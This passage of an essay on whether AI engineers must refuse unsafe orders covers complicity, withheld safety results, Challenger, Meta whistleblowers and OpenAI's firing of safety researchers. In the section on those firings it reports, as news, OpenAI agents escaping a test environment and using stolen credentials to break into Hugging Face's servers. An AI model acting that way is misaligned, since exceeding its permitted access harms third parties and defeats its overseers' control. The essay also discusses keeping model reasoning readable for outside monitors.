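The claim is harder to defend if taking part would save some of the people who hold it. Williams's other example is Jim, a visitor to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself, and the prisoners beg him to accept. Suppose, similarly, that the engineer could release the model with a partial filter, so that one user would die instead of ten, and that her replacement would release it without a filter. If asked, the users would want her to release the filtered model, and it is hard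 to see how she would wrong them by doing so.

The replacement argument could then defeat the duty to refuse, but only if the release is practically certain, her involvement would prevent much of the harm, and she can't provide the filter without also releasing the model. The last condition will rarely hold, because she can usually decline to release the model and still offer to build the filter.

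### Taking part

Christopher Kutz thinks that people can be accountable for a wrong even if they neither caused it nor could have prevented it. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes Kutz's main example, the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 planes carried 8,000 crewmen, and the city would have burned just as badly with one fewer plane. Every crewman could say that he made no difference. Kutz holds that they were still accountable, because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

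Levine doesn't think anyone should accuse individual crewmen of homicide. But they have a connection to the dead that a man who stayed in Iowa doesn't, and it calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace afterwards. There would be something wrong with a crewman who said he didn't care what happened because he had no effect on how many people died.

Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) distinguishes taking part in a joint project from helping with a wrong that one doesn't intend to promote. An engineer on a team that releases a model is taking part in a joint project, while the canteen cook who feeds the team is at most helping. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative that suits employment even better, on which a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles by which the organisation runs. A release manager at a company that ships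 models regardless of test results might be complicit in this way even in a week when she ships nothing.

Other philosophers tie complicity more closely to causation. Gardner argues that accomplices make a difference through the people they help. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that in many cases of legal complicity nobody can sort out the causes, so it should be enough that the accomplice's help could have contributed. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks that causal accounts can handle the standard cases but miss some genuine complicity. The dispute matters little for an engineer who carries out the release herself, but more for a colleague who wrote a backup release script that nobody ran. On Gardner's view he doesn't seem to be an accomplice, while Kutz could hold him accountable.

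The expected-harm sum, Glover's beans and Parfit's later view all concern what happens to the people a project might hurt. They therefore belong with the appeal to other people's good, although they add up harms and have little to do with shared institutions. Kutz is concerned with what the agent herself has joined in and what she has to answer for. Williams shares this concern with the agent, and complains that utilitarians leave no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for his own actions. The users' claim not to be poisoned is about the users, but it also limits what the engineer may do to them, whatever her colleagues do.

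If the engineer's duty to refuse were based only on keeping her own record clean, it would be open to Glover's charge of self-indulgence. He retells a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel uses an onion, the one thing a wicked old woman ever gave to a beggar, to pull her out of a lake of fire. Other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. The charge would be fair if the engineer left ten users to die so that she could say she had no part in it, but not if she refuses because they have a claim against her and then does what she can to stop the release.

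### Rules for people who may be fooling themselves

All these calculations assume that the engineer can judge the odds. William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI preparing for AI systems smarter than most people, doubts that anyone in her position can do this reliably. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he recommends principles that would work tolerably well even for someone who is biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated. He points out that people could make plausible arguments, based on the consequences, both for joining the Manhattan Project and for dropping the bomb on Japan.

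Saunders says a company is racing when it thinks the world will be better off if it wins than if a rival does, and for that reason does something that would otherwise be bad. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole company, and the engineer's manager may use it too. If her refusal stops the project but a competitor builds the same model, she has prevented less harm than the sum suggests. Saunders would have companies check whether the rival is really close, compare how bad it would be for each to win, try negotiating, and write down in advance when they would stop. An employee can do much the same by finding out who would replace her and deciding beforehand which instructions she won't follow.

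He also thinks that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the person is confident that their estimate isn't off by a factor of ten. In the invented example with the more careless replacement, staying prevents 29.4 in a million and gives up a chance to prevent 20 in a million, a ratio of only about 1.5. For the ratio to reach ten, the replacement would have to add about 200 in a million, making the whole project a fifth more dangerous.

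One objection is that refusing can also have irreversible costs. If a worker refuses and a careless replacement causes a disaster, refusing wasn't the cautious choice. Saunders says he fears the costs of action more than those of inaction, but the replacement argument makes it unclear whether such a disaster is a cost of action or of inaction.

A better reason for a margin is that most of an employee's incentives favour staying. Her salary, shares and friendships at work tempt her to believe that her replacement would be careless, and overestimating that carelessness by a factor of three is enough to reverse the result of the calculation. An engineer who has just quarrelled with her manager has the opposite bias and should be suspicious of her desire to leave.

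Saunders also favours asking which rules would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt. If every worried employee stays because her replacement might be worse, dangerous projects remain fully staffed. If most of them refuse unless the case for staying is very strong, companies will struggle to find replacements, and each refusal is more likely to succeed. This doesn't help an employee whose colleagues don't follow the rule, though it gives her a reason to tell them that she does.

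When people can't uphold their own principles inside an organisation, Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave, as he eventually did.

### Whether careful people should stay

So far *d* has been positive, on the assumption that careful employees make a project safer. Ellen thinks that even safety researchers don't. In Ellen's view, engineers make AI systems more complex faster than researchers can learn to contain them, and techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell more useful models. Research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can move researchers to product work and dismiss them if they decline. A safety team that looks serious also helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

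If Ellen is right, *d* is negative for many of these jobs, and the world is better off with a less impressive replacement. Ellen accepted this, and would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that lists jobs at AI companies, disagreed in a reply. It thought working at one could be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. But the article it cited also said that people should take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and that the answer varies with the person and the role.

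Ellen lists ways safety research could do harm but doesn't indicate how much. The point about reputation is probably the strongest, because a famous researcher can lend a company credibility whether or not her research works, but it hardly applies to an unknown engineer. If colleagues' beliefs converge, as the commenter suggests, a careful employee may make her colleagues more careful, or she may gradually come to think as they do. Ellen worries that long hours among people on the same pay have the second effect.

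Saunders's experience gives some support to both sides. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring and responding to dangerous abilities, left open whether the company would release a model that it rated at the highest level of risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued that the company should commit to not releasing such a model unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made the commitment. Less concerned employees might never have asked for it. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up later left the company.

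An engineer who stays to make things safer should therefore be able to name a decision she has changed or has a realistic chance of changing soon. If she can't name one after a year, her estimate of *d* was probably too high.

Most of this dispute is about whether to work at an AI company at all, but the engineer can refuse an instruction without resigning. She may want to save her refusals for instructions that matter, since the company could dismiss her, which would end whatever good she does there. But the case for keeping careful people at the company is that they will sometimes act differently from their replacements. If she releases the lethal model because someone else would have, her presence has not made the users any safer.

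## Instructions to withhold safety work

An engineer who refuses to release a model does so by not acting. But some instructions tell her not to act, such as not to run a test, add a filter or include a result in a report. She appears to do nothing when she obeys one of these, so she can easily think she isn't wronging anyone.

It is also harder to picture how an employee would refuse an order to withhold safety work. She can refuse to release a model by doing nothing, but to defy an order not to test it, she would have to run the test on the company's computers, and the company can lock her out of them. If she ran the test secretly, she would be deceiving her manager rather than refusing the order.

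Other people's decisions usually depend on safety work. Somebody signs a certificate, sends a report or approves a release because the tests went well, or because everyone assumes they did. An employee who can't run a test can still refuse to sign as if she had run it. So she needs to find out what the company will do without the work, and whether she will take part.

### Results, tests and staff

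Suppressing a result is the clearest case of wrongdoing. A company that sends evaluators a safety report implies that it includes the important results. An engineer who leaves out a failure helps deceive them, just as if she had written "no failures found". Someone whose job is to report can therefore violate the prohibition on deception by doing nothing, contrary to Berkeley's view that a person can keep every prohibition by not acting.

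Researchers leave things out for good reasons too. A team may drop a run because somebody loaded the wrong model. A fair test is whether the manager would object to a footnote in the report saying what was left out and why. If he would, he is probably relying on readers not knowing.

Dropping a test is often an ordinary budget decision, since no company can run every test its staff suggest. A manager wrongs nobody by cancelling one if another test covers the same danger, or if the product stays in the laboratory. He does wrong if he exposes people to a serious risk that nobody has measured, or if he cancels the test because he expects a bad result and would rather not know. The same goes for safeguards. An order not to build the filter for lethal doses injures no one while the model stays inside the company, so the engineer's main duty is to refuse to release the model without it.

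Moving someone off safety work is the hardest of the three to condemn, because people outside a company have no claim to a particular engineer's time, even though they have a claim not to be harmed by the company's products. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks, became an intern on a healthcare project in 2025. He announced the change cheerfully, and OpenAI said it had spread his team's work across several other teams. Whether the change harmed anyone depends on whether those teams did the work.

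An otherwise acceptable budget decision can be wrong if it breaks a public promise. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI systems. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, said when he left in 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute". Lawmakers and customers may have trusted the company partly because of that promise. A researcher who accepts a transfer doesn't break the company's promise, but she should say in writing which work will stop, and object if the company keeps citing her as evidence that the work continues.

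A manager who wants to avoid a bad result can delete it, cancel the test that would produce it, or transfer the person who would run the test.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets built by the contractor Morton Thiokol. The rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold.

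The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had blown past the main seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

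On a conference call with NASA that began at about 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, but gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. In Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center, Mason quietly asked whether anyone else was in favour of launching. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his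 management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Kilminster returned to the line to recommend launching.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they couldn't. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly for numbers, he had none. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back into shape, but that work wasn't finished in the autumn, which weakened the case for caution in January.

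The evidence was incomplete. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that it was "not totally conclusive", though it pointed in the wrong direction. But the engineers didn't need proof to justify waiting. Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew would be 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay. Refusing is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*), so a chance of disaster above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, would justify the delay.

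Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, worried that a 53°F limit might prevent a launch until April. If waiting meant 70 lost days, the threshold would rise to 70/1,070, or about 6.5 per cent. But NASA could have decided against launching at 26°F without accepting a permanent limit of 53°F. McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, because he doubted that every part of the rocket had qualified even at 40°F.

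### What refusal could have meant

Nobody ordered Boisjoly to do anything that night. He had no document to sign, and the managers didn't ask him to help write the case for launching. He told the Commission that he'd had his say and would never take away management's right to hear from an engineer and then decide. On that view, his duty ended when he stopped arguing.

Lund had a far better chance of stopping the launch than one engineer in a team of twenty would have had. Mason was asking him to withdraw a recommendation he had just made, and NASA had said it wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. If Lund had refused, Mason could still have overruled him, but would then have had to either tell NASA that the head of engineering disagreed or hide it.

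A refusal to sign could achieve much less. McDonald is remembered for refusing to sign the recommendation to launch, which Kilminster then signed. Mulloy, however, testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all such documents. If a colleague will sign instead and nobody higher up hears about the refusal, the people making the decision learn nothing from it.

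When Kilminster had finished, NASA's shuttle project manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. Hardy and Mulloy recalled that nobody answered. Boisjoly said that nobody had polled him, which may be true if Reinartz asked only the group as a whole. If anyone at Thiokol had answered that the engineers still disagreed, they would not have been revealing a secret to an outsider, because NASA was the customer and had asked.

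At about 11:30 pm Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, a more senior NASA manager, about bad weather where ships were due to recover the boosters. He didn't mention the seals, because he thought his own level of management had dealt with them. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. The astronauts had accepted the risks of spaceflight, but nobody had told them about the risk from the seals.

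William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre where Hardy worked, testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimous. His testimony came after the disaster, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the people in charge were "highly unlikely" to have launched if they had known all the facts.

In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blames the private discussion among Thiokol's managers. His criticism is persuasive even if the managers sincerely thought the launch was safe. Their engineers were firmly opposed when the managers left the conference call, but the managers returned with a recommendation that didn't mention the opposition. They suppressed a result, though nobody falsified a number. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald later told the Commission about the call. His disclosure came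 too late to save the crew, but it helped investigators find out why NASA had gone ahead.

### Child-safety research at Meta

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers testified to a US Senate subcommittee about research on the company's virtual-reality headsets. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026) is the transcript. Jason Sattizahn said his team's research in Germany had found strangers demanding nude photographs and sex acts from children too young to be using the headsets. He testified that Meta told the team to erase the evidence and told him to stop gathering data on emotional and psychological harm.

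PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* summarises a Washington Post report about an interview in which a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother. Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted.

Cayce Savage, who studied young users, said that a company lawyer decided what she could research and checked that her reports wouldn't expose Meta to risk. She couldn't tell senators what share of children were harmed, because Meta hadn't let her find out. She also saw a motive for not counting underage users, because if Meta acknowledged them, it would have to remove them and report fewer active users to shareholders.

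Their complaints cover all three kinds of withholding. Erasing the interview would suppress a result, and telling researchers not to ask about harm would drop a test. Savage (2025) adds in *Written Statement of Cayce Savage* that child safety wasn't a priority until regulators applied pressure. That alone could be a bad decision about resources, though it is harder to defend if the company was meanwhile selling headsets it knew children used.

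Meta rejected the allegations. It said the researchers' supporters had picked out leaked documents to build a false story. It also said it had never banned research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects such as youth safety and well-being since the start of 2022. According to Meta, privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, called Meta's answers to the Post "dishonest, at best".

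The number of studies doesn't settle much, because a company can approve 180 studies and still forbid research on the most important questions. The privacy argument is stronger. If the law required Meta to delete a child's recording, a researcher who refused to delete it might wrong the child she wanted to protect. But a report can usually state that a child described being propositioned without identifying him. Privacy may therefore explain why Meta would delete the recording, but it doesn't explain why Meta would delete the finding too.

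The witnesses testified under oath and from direct experience, which makes their accounts more credible, but a hearing doesn't test evidence as thoroughly as a trial does. Senator Grassley said Meta dismissed Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about a children's privacy law. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.

Savage's testimony also suggests how a researcher in her position could refuse. She said the company began using her work to silence users so that it could claim not to know about the harm. A researcher does more than keep quiet when her careful study helps make a misleading account believable. If she can't get the missing finding restored, she can at least insist that the company take her name off the report.

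### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a testing environment. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers while looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack. METR's August report revealed how large the attack was.

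OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. The three researchers' case is mainly about what employees may share with outsiders, and nobody has shown that OpenAI ordered any of them to hide a safety result.

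The three researchers say OpenAI's reasons for firing them were pretexts. All had pressed for AI models whose reasoning people can read and check, or for slower development. In posts reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

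OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the three described, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

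The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation. In September a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's newest model, and the company looked for the source. It suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, of passing on what the researchers had told him. He denies leaking anything. Security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

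Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company objected to.

Outsiders therefore don't know what information, if any, the researchers mishandled, or whether their views influenced the decision. Both explanations could be partly true. A company might find a real violation and punish it severely because the employee had become a nuisance. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rules, which it hasn't published.

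The dismissals may discourage other employees, whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outside groups. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) quotes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI's leaders for clear rules about such contact "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked the company to protect whistleblowers.

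Inc. Russia (2026) reported that in November OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations access to its internal systems but kept the right to withhold some material. California's attorney general sued the company the same month over the July attack (The Vanguard, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has tested his claims, and OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has. The suit is about how OpenAI controlled its agents, so it may never establish why the three employees lost their jobs.

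### What a role requires

Thiokol's engineers had a duty to speak about the defect in the rocket's seals because NASA relied on them to judge the seals. Most people have no duty to tell strangers about a defect in someone else's rocket, but a job can create one by making other people depend on one person's knowledge.

Professional codes put some of these duties in writing. The US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." An engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing, says that the public good should be the central concern in all professional computing work. It asks members to report signs of risks that might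 cause harm, and accepts that they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. It also warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

Many AI engineers belong to neither organisation, so they may never have promised to follow these codes. The codes still describe what the public can reasonably expect of people who do safety-critical work. An engineer who presents herself to evaluators as responsible for testing invites them to trust her, even if she belongs to neither organisation.

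The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola give a more general account of such duties. *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (Ceva and Bocchiola 2018) argues that disclosure is a duty when it is part of an organisation's own practices of public accountability, while one person's act of dissent may deserve praise but isn't a duty. *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within* (Bocchiola and Ceva 2021) describes whistleblowing as part of an ethics of office. People who hold positions in an institution share responsibility for examining how it works and correcting its faults, so reporting a wrong should be a normal part of their jobs.

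This fits Challenger well. NASA had a series of reviews that were supposed to bring warnings to senior managers. On this view, Mulloy didn't need to be a hero to mention the seals to Aldrich, because the reviews were partly for passing on that kind of warning.

It is less clear how the view applies to a private company with no such practice. Its staff can't use a channel that doesn't exist, but the company can't remove their responsibility by failing to build one, or employees of the worst-run companies would have the fewest duties. Ceva and Bocchiola's argument seems to imply that employees should first press for a proper channel, as the three OpenAI researchers did when they asked for clear rules. A company that sends reports to outside evaluators has taken on some public accountability, so the engineer who prepares a report has a duty to make it honest.

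### When refusing isn't enough

Refusing to hide a result doesn't logically commit the engineer to disclosing it. She can say "I won't take this out" and do nothing more. If her manager gives in and the result stays, she has nothing left to disclose. But if he asks a colleague to delete it, the evaluators still need the result.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known set of conditions for going public. He developed them in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He held that disclosure is permissible if the first three conditions hold and obligatory only if all five do:

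1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public or to its employees.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. If he does nothing effective, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
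5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

The engineer's evidence about lethal doses could easily meet the fourth condition, since anyone can read the conversation, but Boisjoly would have struggled to meet it before the launch. The third condition didn't suit his situation either, because he had only about twelve hours and the board was unlikely to meet overnight. De George's list is a sensible guide when there is time, but an employee facing an immediate danger has to skip steps.

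The fifth condition limits the duty most. It excuses employees of a company so powerful that no disclosure would change anything, even though such a company may do the most harm. This exemption is easier to accept when disclosure would end the employee's career than when it would take only a short conversation.

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1996 that conditions like these don't fit the famous cases. Boisjoly, for example, testified after the crew had died, so his testimony couldn't prevent the harm. Davis based the duty on complicity instead. He held that an employee must reveal a serious wrong when her work for the organisation will contribute to it unless she speaks.

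Refusing to delete the result may therefore not be enough. Suppose the engineer ran the other nineteen tests in the report. Her honest work makes the report convincing even though it misleads by omitting the result. She could end her contribution by withdrawing her pages, but if the company sends them anyway, only a correction will stop it from using her work to mislead the evaluators.

The engineer has even less choice if the evaluators ask her whether the report is complete. Silence in answer to Reinartz's question sounded like agreement, and an evasive answer from her would sound like agreement too. She can decline to discuss the details, but she can't let the evaluators think the company has told them everything.

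### Confidentiality and dangerous information

An employee's promise to keep her company's secrets can't oblige her to deceive people about a danger to them, just as a promise to obey Bob can't oblige someone to murder John. Most of the promise is still valid, because competitors have no right to the company's designs and users have a claim to the privacy of their conversations.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including William Saunders, published an open letter, usually called the Right to Warn letter, about companies using confidentiality agreements to silence staff. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* explains that the letter followed reports that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and risking their shares in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,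 said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it from recent exit documents.

The letter asked companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, to allow open criticism, and not to retaliate. It argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable while governments did so little. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The signatories wanted protection for speaking out, which later whistleblower laws partly provide, but didn't ask for a right to refuse work.

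They also accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. An employee can usually do this by telling the fewest people who can act on the warning and giving them only what they need. The engineer should start with the evaluators, who are already reading the company's results in confidence. She could tell them that the company left out one test of medical advice and offer to show them the result. She would have no reason to send them the model's code.

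Some safety results are themselves dangerous. Suppose a test shows a model giving working instructions for a biological weapon. If the engineer published the conversation as proof, she could cause the harm she wanted to prevent. A regulator or evaluator with secure facilities may need to see it, but the public only needs to know that the model failed and that the company went ahead anyway. If she can't find anyone able to receive the details safely, she should keep them to herself and still refuse to certify the model.

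Secrets are hardest to handle when they are both commercially valuable and important for safety. Balesni worried about designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR but makes exceptions, including one for model architectures, which it thinks have a high risk of leaking. But an outside group that can't learn about the design may be unable to tell whether anyone can still monitor the model. Balesni says he had permission to discuss the subject with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets first. An employee who doesn't have permission could tell the evaluators that the design has made one of their tests unreliable, without explaining how the design works.

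## What the duty requires and how much it may cost

After telling the evaluators about the missing result, the engineer still has to decide what she should do about her job. She could object to her manager's instructions but follow them, refuse them and stay, resign, or persuade her colleagues to stop work with her.

If it is wrong for an employee to release a model, it is also wrong for her to release it under protest, so objecting alone doesn't fulfil a duty to refuse. Declining, resigning and striking all fulfil it, because in each case she doesn't release the model. These options differ in how much harm they can prevent and how much influence she keeps.

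| What she does | What it prevents | Influence she gives up | Which ground favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects but complies | Nothing, unless she changes her manager's mind | Very little at first, but managers learn to ignore objections that never lead to refusal | Neither, if the act is clearly wrong |
| Declines the task and stays | Her own part in it, and the harm itself if nobody replaces her | Some trust, and perhaps her place on the project | Both, though a transfer satisfies only her conscience |
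| Resigns | Everything she would have contributed later | Her access, and her part in any later refusal by the team | Conscience, if she can't bear to stay; the common good, if her remaining work supports the harm or her leaving warns others |
| Stops work with colleagues | The harm itself, if enough of them join | Little if they win, everything if the company dismisses them | The common good, since a right of conscience never obliges her to recruit anyone |

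### Objecting and carrying on

In ordinary disagreements, an employee owes only an objection. Objections can also draw attention to a danger that no single instruction creates. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which called for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns. But OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

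Google employees achieved less with a letter in April 2026, when more than 600 of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work, as Common Dreams reported. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Google still made an agreement with the Pentagon that gave the company no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations. Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other technology companies.

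Letters help employees who share an objection find each other. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, posted his objections in an internal channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and privately asked them to sign a petition. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

### Declining the task and staying

The engineer can usually fulfil her duty just by declining the task. She gives up less than she would by resigning, and she can still argue about the next release.

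Some workers want a formal right to refuse. In May 2026 DeepMind's British staff launched a bid for what would be the first union at a leading AI company (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Their demands included an individual right to refuse projects they morally object to (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). A company could grant this right of conscience to every objector and still continue the projects. The workers also wanted an independent ethics body and the return of a pledge not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, which would protect people outside the company.

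A worker who moves to another project may still contribute to the harmful one. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) describes a mathematician who refuses to build tools for spying on journalists. His employer lets him build tools for catching tax evaders instead, which he doesn't mind, and then uses those tools on the journalists. Chiodo calls this "faux choice". General-purpose AI makes it common, because an engineer who declines a military project may spend the next month improving the model that the military uses. Declining and staying works best when the engineer can separate the harmful task from the rest of her job, as she can with the report.

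### Why refusal doesn't license sabotage

An engineer who expects her manager to find a replacement may want to do more than refuse. She could pretend the release failed, or damage the code so that nobody could release it.

The employee's duty to refuse doesn't permit her to break the company's software or falsify her test logs. She fulfils the duty completely by not releasing the model, so either act would need its own justification. The company still has a claim to its property, and colleagues who rely on the logs have a claim to the truth.

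Refusing openly also limits the damage if she is mistaken. Her manager can show her a filter she missed, and the company loses a day. If she secretly corrupts the model, nobody knows there is a mistake to correct, and the damaged model may fail in a more dangerous way.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) lists 37 kinds of action that tech workers could take, including working slowly on purpose, hiring weak candidates and sabotaging products. The activists who rated the list thought that working slowly and similar tactics achieved the least. They rated violence highest for both impact and risk, but these are the opinions of a handful of people, and an effective act can still be wrong. The engineer refuses because she may not injure people who have done nothing to deserve it, and that reason also rules out violence against her colleagues.

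Deception may be justified in an emergency, as when someone lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding. An engineer who finds a model attacking a hospital's computers may also shut it down without waiting for permission. But she can tell her manager immediately afterwards, whereas sabotage usually works only while it stays secret.

### Leaving over what the company does

Several AI researchers resigned in 2026 over their company's general direction rather than a particular order. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he left in September, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

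Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. According to Nolan, both still worked at Anthropic.

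Coxon and these colleagues largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a worried person does more good inside a company, which returns to the replacement argument. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors.

Coxon seems to have gained influence by resigning. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A New York Times report in The Irish Times describes AI workers urging their executives to pause, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer and alarmed many of the same people, so nobody can say how much Coxon's resignation contributed. Later resignations are unlikely to get as much attention.

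Sofia Liguori, who used machine learning at Google DeepMind to help electricity grids route power more efficiently, tried staying before she left. According to HR News, she nearly didn't return from maternity leave because of the war in Gaza, but a departing colleague put her in touch with union organisers and she stayed for another year. She helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. After the Pentagon deal in April, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a while. She left in October, telling an interviewer, "We should have gone on strike this year".

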